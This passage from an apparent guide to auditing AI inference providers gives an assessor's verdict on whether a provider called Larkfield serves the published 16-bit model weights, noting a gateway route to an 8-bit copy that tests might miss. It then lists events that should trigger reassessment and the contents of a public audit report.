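Larkfield has not demonstrated its claim. If the hardware is sound, requests that reached the eight attested machines got answers from the published 16-bit weights. The gateway could also send requests to an 8-bit copy, which neither customers nor the output test would reliably detect. Larkfield's records show no such requests in the last seven days, but we cannot say what happened in the other 23 days. The smaller model we tested is unlikely to have answered 5% or more of requests. We did not assess confidentiality, filters or billing.

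A score of eight checks out of nine would be misleading because requests that take the overflow route bypass the checks on the model machines. In the verdict, the assessor also does not accuse Larkfield of substitution, having found an opportunity for it but no sign that anyone took it. Larkfield could repair the link by listing the permitted machines and their weight fingerprints in the gateway's measured settings. The assessor could then retest only the gateway.

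### When to repeat it, and what to publish

Camargo points out that a model can behave differently on two dates under the same name, because the provider has changed the policies around it. An assessment therefore needs an end date as well as a version. Any of these events should reopen the links it affects:

- a new measurement for a gateway or model machine
- a new weight fingerprint, adapter or alias
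- a change to the system prompt, sampling settings, filters or price rules
- a new owner, location or type of hardware
- a published flaw in the model server, the TEE or the client
- an attestation that the log doesn't explain, or a failed output test

For each release between full assessments, automated tools can repeat the rebuild, the fingerprint check and the tests that use bad evidence, while a person reads the changes. A full assessment every year and after any breach seems a reasonable minimum, though no study has tested that interval.

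The public report should let a stranger repeat the work and see where it stopped. It should contain:

- the exact claim, the adversary, the dates, and the versions and fingerprints examined
- who paid, what access the assessor had and what the provider refused
- the evidence, test and result for each link, including links not assessed
- the sample size, the rate of false alarms and the smallest substitution the test could reliably detect
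- every open flaw, with the provider's reply
- what the assessment left out, when it expires and the assessor's signature

*Auditing a project* also asks for a plain-language statement of confidence, with phrases such as "I could not rule out …". For the hidden tests, the assessor can publish a hash of the prompts beforehand and the prompts once they are no longer in use. Readers can then confirm that the assessor didn't pick the prompts after seeing the answers.

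If the report also lists the assessed measurements in machine-readable form, a client can refuse any version the assessor hasn't covered. The client would need an exception for urgent security fixes, such as accepting a logged fix for a few days while the assessor reads the changes.
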